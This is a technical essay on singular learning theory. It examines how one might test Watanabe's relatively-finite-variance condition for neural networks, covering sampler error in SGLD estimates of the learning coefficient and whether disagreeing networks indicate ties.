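If a network fits its training labels perfectly, the condition has to be tested on fresh data. Lau and colleagues found that the training loss of ResNet18 reached zero in most of their runs. If the loss at w* is zero on every training example, moving the weights away from w* cannot lower it on any of them. Every change in loss then lies between 0 and some maximum M, so the mean change is at least 1/M times the mean squared change. The network would therefore pass the test on its training set whatever the true distribution was.

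w* is usually not a minimum of the loss on fresh data, because training minimized the loss on a different sample. The experimenter could continue training on a second large dataset until the loss stops falling, then measure the ratio on a third. This is more practical for language models, for which new text is plentiful, than for models trained on small image datasets. The theory assumes independent observations, so it would be safer to treat whole documents as the observations than neighbouring words.

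#### How much data the test needs

With M′ fresh observations, the standard error of the mean change K is about √(E[f²]/M′). If the ratio K/E[f²] is c, K exceeds this error only when it is above 1/(cM′). For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and c = 0.1, that limit is 0.001. The dataset has 50,000 training images, so Watanabe's proof needs the condition to hold down to about K = 1/50,000, or 0.00002, and checking it there would take a test set 50 times larger.

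The test could still detect a severe failure. On Watanabe's curve, the ratio is about 0.07 at K = 0.01. With a million fresh observations, an experimenter could measure its fall to about 0.008 at K = 0.00013, below which noise would obscure the mean. If the condition held with a reasonably large constant, the ratio would level off. No finite experiment can prove that the ratio stays above a positive constant as w approaches w*, but an experiment could find the range of K over which a useful constant exists.

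To help interpret the result, the experimenter could keep the weights and inputs but draw new labels from the network's own predictions. The truth would then be realizable, and the ratio should approach ½ near w* in every direction that changes the predictions to first order. A much lower ratio with the real labels would be due to the misfit.

Comparing λ between the two sets of labels can also reveal a failure of the condition. In classification, if the real and predicted probabilities of every label stay above some positive number, relatively finite variance implies that K is at least a constant times the divergence from the trained network. Watanabe's comparison rule then implies that λ is at least as large with real labels as with artificial ones. On the curve, λ is ¼ with real labels and ½ with artificial ones, so the exact values would reveal the failure. The usual sampling estimate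 does not, because it returns ½ in both cases.

### Measuring the functional variance

The second possible test uses the functional variance V_n, whose average has a finite limit if the condition holds. An experimenter could estimate V_n at several sample sizes and check whether it levels off. In two examples where the condition fails, Watanabe's curve and a circle of ties, V_n grows by factors of about 2.2 and 3.2 with ten times as much data.

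Researchers who already sample from a local posterior could reuse their samples to check the condition, but they would need to look at βV_n instead of V_n. At β = 1/log n the posterior is wider, and V_n grows like log n even in a regular problem, while βV_n stays bounded when the condition holds.

A rising V_n would not be conclusive, because V_n can rise even if the condition holds. Watanabe's review describes how the posterior can jump from one region to another as n increases, because a region with a lower loss but a larger λ becomes preferable. Such jumps can raise V_n. V_n can also rise for a long time near a tie and level off only when there are enough data to separate the two distributions. Conversely, V_n could stay small because the sampler never leaves one region and misses a tie with another.

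### Sampler error and slow convergence

Any test based on V_n or λ̂ depends on the quality of the sampler. Standard proofs that SGLD converges assume, for example, that the gradient of the log posterior changes at a bounded rate. *From Global to Local* proves that this assumption fails for linear networks with two or more layers, because the loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher in the weights.

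That paper also reports the resulting errors on linear networks with known coefficients. At the most degenerate parameters, SGLD's estimates were too low and varied widely. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, systematically overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate parameters, for reasons the paper leaves unexplained. In the transformer experiment, RMSPropSGLD produced invalid numbers when the step size was too large, which made the failure obvious, whereas ordinary SGLD can give a plausible wrong answer.

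Success on linear networks is also limited evidence for nonlinear ones. *From Global to Local* points out that the local coefficient of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the network's function, counted at typical optimal weights nearby. In general, half this number is only an upper bound on the coefficient, so nonlinear networks can be more degenerate than any of the linear test cases.

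Even with a perfect sampler, an estimate of λ from two tempered averages would have a large statistical error. Liu and Suzuki (2024) show in *Learning under Singularity* that this error is of order 1/√(log n) when the standard theory applies. That factor falls only from 0.27 at a million observations to 0.19 at a trillion. If the estimate drifted as n increased, an experimenter could not easily tell whether it was converging slowly or the condition had failed.

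### Networks that disagree

Networks trained with different random seeds often reach nearly the same accuracy but disagree on some individual inputs. Machine learning researchers discuss such cases as *predictive multiplicity* and *underspecification*. At first sight, this suggests that ties are common in practice.

For example, suppose that two classifiers disagree on 6% of inputs and that each is right on half of these. Where they disagree, the classifier that is right gives the true label a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. Their predictions are identical on all other inputs. The two classifiers have the same expected loss, but the mean square of their log-likelihood ratio is s² ≈ 0.52.

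This is a tie in the sense of Watanabe's theory only if no weights in the model do better. Otherwise, let Δ be the larger of the two classifiers' excess losses over the best possible weights. At least one of them must differ from the best fit by a mean square of s²/4 or more, and therefore

c ≤ 4Δ/s².

If both classifiers are within 0.01 of the best possible loss, c is at most 0.08, which is a near tie. If they are only within 0.1, the bound is 0.77, which tells us almost nothing because c cannot be much above ½ even for a realizable truth. We can't compute Δ from test accuracy, because nobody knows the lowest loss the architecture can reach.

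A test set also cannot show that two losses are exactly equal. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference between these classifiers' losses is 0.007. A true difference of 0.005 would be undetectable, although it would equal the standard error at about 21,000 observations. Disagreement between accurate networks is therefore at most evidence that their losses are nearly equal.

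The evidence is weaker for two further reasons. First, the condition takes averages over the true distribution, so networks that differ only on inputs outside the training distribution count as the same distribution, not as a tie between different ones. Second, separately trained networks usually have distant weights, so their disagreement has no direct bearing on whether the condition holds in a small ball around either network's weights.

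### Sufficient but not necessary

Lau and colleagues defend using the theory by arguing that its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many results, and that researchers can relax most of them case by case. The normal model with an unbounded mean is a clear example, since relatively finite variance fails there only because of distant parameters.

The defence is weaker when the condition fails close to the best fit. In the known examples, such as the curve and the circle of ties, the free energy changes by a power of n, which eventually outgrows any log n term. The failure can matter even if it affects only a small part of the optimal set, because the posterior will concentrate there once n is large enough. Nobody has shown that the λ log n formula still holds for neural networks when the condition fails in this way.

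Many applications depend less on the formula. When Lau and colleagues compare estimates across learning rates, they use λ̂ to measure how quickly the loss rises around the trained weights. This measure is meaningful at a fixed sample size, whether or not it converges to λ. *Towards Spectroscopy* and related papers use *susceptibilities* to study how parts of a network respond to particular data. These are also meaningful at a fixed sample size, because they are covariances under the local posterior and their definition doesn't require n to go to infinity.

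Claims about which solutions have higher posterior probability do depend on the asymptotic theory. *Patterning* (2026), for example, states that λ "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". This is correct if the condition holds and the algorithms make the same predictions on the training distribution, for example when they differ only on inputs outside it. If their predictions differ on the training distribution and no other weights have lower loss, then in large samples which one the posterior favors depends on chance variation in the data. Lau and colleagues add that theorists have established the role of λ only for Bayesian learning, although they suspect that it extends to networks trained by gradient descent.
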